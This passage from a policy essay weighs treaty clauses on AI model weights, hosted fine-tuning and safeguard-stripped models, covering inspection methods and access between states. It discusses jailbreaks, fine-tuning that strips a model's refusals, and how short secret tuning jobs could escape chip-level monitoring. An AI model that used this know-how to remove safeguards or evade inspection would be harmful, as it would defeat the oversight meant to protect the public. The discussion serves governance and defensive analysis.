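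The other half of his paper is more persuasive. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users will move to informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules. As evidence that restrictions push trade underground, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Weights would be easier to smuggle than chips because a smuggler can send them over the internet.

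But he also describes a middle course, in which governments restrict the weights and offer subsidised, monitored cloud services. He expects this to keep more activity where auditors can see it, although people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Hosted fine-tuning under approved controls is one such service. His displacement argument therefore supports a clause that bans transfer of the weights but keeps supervised modification legal, even though he prefers open weights with hardware controls.

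This argument depends heavily on which countries join the agreement. GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese developer, so an agreement without China could not have stopped its release. A new clause also would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Ordinary customers and jailbreaks

A modification clause would impose checks on many customers with harmless aims. A treaty could limit this burden by exempting older and weaker models, much as Section 123 reserves its broadest control on alteration for the most sensitive materials. The exemption would cover most of the hosted fine-tuning now on sale.

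Customers of listed models would still face delays. Anthropic's targets for reviewing applications to its cyber programme give a rough idea of how long vetting takes: two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, where high demand has slowed reviews. A bank could accept a two-day wait. The evidence that Anthropic asks of small testing firms would be a bigger obstacle, since it includes a year-old business registration and at least two staff with recognised certificates. A treaty that demanded this much of everyone would favour large companies.

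Another objection is that an attacker doesn't need fine-tuning if a well-worded prompt gets the same answer. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier models were not robust to jailbreaks and that working prompts were relatively easy to find. If this were still true of every listed model, a modification clause would barely slow attackers down, and it would inconvenience honest customers.

A jailbreak, though, has to get past the model's refusals again in each new conversation, and the provider can fix the weakness for everyone once it knows about it. Retraining changes how the model responds even to plainly worded requests, and the change lasts until someone deletes the tuned version. Judging by OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaking also seems to be getting harder, which makes retraining more valuable to an attacker.

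A treaty should not treat every successful jailbreak as a breach, because providers might then be unable to offer any listed model legally. It could require providers to fix known jailbreaks within a set time, and apply the stripped-model clause only to companies that offer a way around the safeguards as a product.

### What an inspector could verify

An inspector could easily confirm a breach of the weights clause if the developer had published the weights, since anyone could download them. A secret transfer would be much harder to detect. The inspector could examine a provider's security and network records, but could not prove that no copy had left the provider's facilities.

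The modification clause gives an inspector more to check, provided the treaty requires good records. The inspector could compare the provider's list of customers with its list of fine-tuning jobs, read the training data and rerun the safety tests on stored adapters. Microsoft's current records would not be enough for these checks.

Checking a random sample of jobs would not find many attackers. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are malicious, and an inspector examines 100 of them perfectly. The chance that the sample contains at least one malicious job is about

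1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or less than one in ten. The inspector would learn more by opening ordinary accounts and submitting known attacks. If the provider caught 28 out of 50, the inspector would know that its controls stop roughly half of these attacks. This test measures whether the controls work, which is what the modification clause requires.

A provider might also leave a job off its list. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring that begins by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. This can reveal a large secret training project, but it is poorly suited to finding a secret adapter, because a short fine-tuning job could escape notice. A data centre with 10,000 chips performs 14.4 million chip-minutes of work a day (10,000 × 24 × 60), and removing a model's refusals might take one chip-minute.

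Gomes describes secure chips that could eventually sign a record of what they had run, which an inspector could search for jobs missing from the provider's list. To catch small jobs, the chips would have to record every change to a listed model's weights, however little computing it used. Researchers have also built a system that uses secure hardware to prove facts about a model, such as its accuracy, and a later version might prove that a tuned model had passed a refusal test. But most secure hardware is still in ordinary processors, and in tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times faster on average. Older AI chips without the new features would also stay in use for years.

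An inspector could check compliance with the stripped-model clause by buying access to a suspect product and asking it for things it should refuse. This would work well against a company that advertises openly, but not against a government that secretly gives its own hackers a stripped model. None of the clauses offers a good way to detect that.

### Unequal access between states

A non-transfer clause would favour countries that already have frontier developers. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, 30 of them with the graphics chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. Countries without these chips can't train their own frontier models, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get AI that no foreign company can switch off.

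O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a US directive in June blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after announcing them. Two weeks later, the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration.

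OpenAI called its restriction temporary, and the model was generally available by November. Still, the episode shows that a government can cut off foreign users at short notice even without a rule on transferring weights. A country that gave up its claim to open weights in return for hosted access would get a service that another government could withdraw.

AI companies have gained a similar power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets them help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. A foreign electric utility that wanted to use this tier to test its own grid would therefore need approval from both.

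Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, even members are not entitled to one another's technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, promises states cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer something similar by requiring providers to serve qualified customers from every member state on the same published terms, and requiring governments to give notice and reasons before cutting anyone off.

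Gomes's proposal for regional authorities would help here. He suggests that organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) or Mercosur (the South American trade bloc) could host authorities that check compliance in their regions. These authorities could also vet customers for hosted fine-tuning, so that a hospital in Kenya would not depend on an American official's judgement. The provider's government could still break its promise and switch the service off, and no wording of the clause can remove that risk while the weights stay abroad.

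### A clause that covers both

A combined clause could ban transfer of the weights and make modification conditional. This version is also an illustration:

> (1) No Party shall transfer or publish the weights of a listed model, or allow anyone in its territory to do so. Each Party shall protect these weights against theft and shall not receive weights stolen or transferred in breach of this clause. (2) A provider may keep a listed model in another Party's territory if it retains control of the weights and the data centre is open to inspection. (3) A provider may change a listed model's weights for a customer only if it vets the customer, checks the whole job, tests the result and keeps the records for inspectors. (4) A provider may knowingly supply a version with weakened safeguards only to vetted users, for stated purposes, and only while it can withdraw that version.

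This clause handles the five cases better than any of the simple ones. It requires states to protect weights and refuse stolen copies, and it bans an open-weight release of a listed model. The German bank can tune its model and run it in Germany once the provider completes the checks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes can continue, but under rules that other governments have agreed to and can inspect.

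If a customer deceives a provider that has carried out all the checks, the provider is not in breach at first. Once it discovers the deception, it is knowingly supplying a version with weakened safeguards and has to withdraw that version. The word "knowingly" also covers a provider that approves harmful requests, whom the 1966 American definition of control would not cover.

The third paragraph is the most likely to fail in practice. "Checks the whole job" could mean a serious audit or a form nobody reads, and a standard written for today's attacks would soon be outdated. The treaty should let a technical body set and revise the details, and should require the provider to catch a minimum share of the attacks inspectors submit. For the most dangerous models, the parties could decide that no available check is good enough and suspend customer fine-tuning until one is.

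The parties would also need a rule for removing models from the list. The obvious one is to remove a model once anyone can download another that is equally capable with its safeguards off, because restricting the listed model would then add little protection. If a major developer's country stayed outside the treaty, that developer's open-weight releases could keep shortening the list. Member governments would have to decide whether a lead of a few months over those releases was worth protecting.
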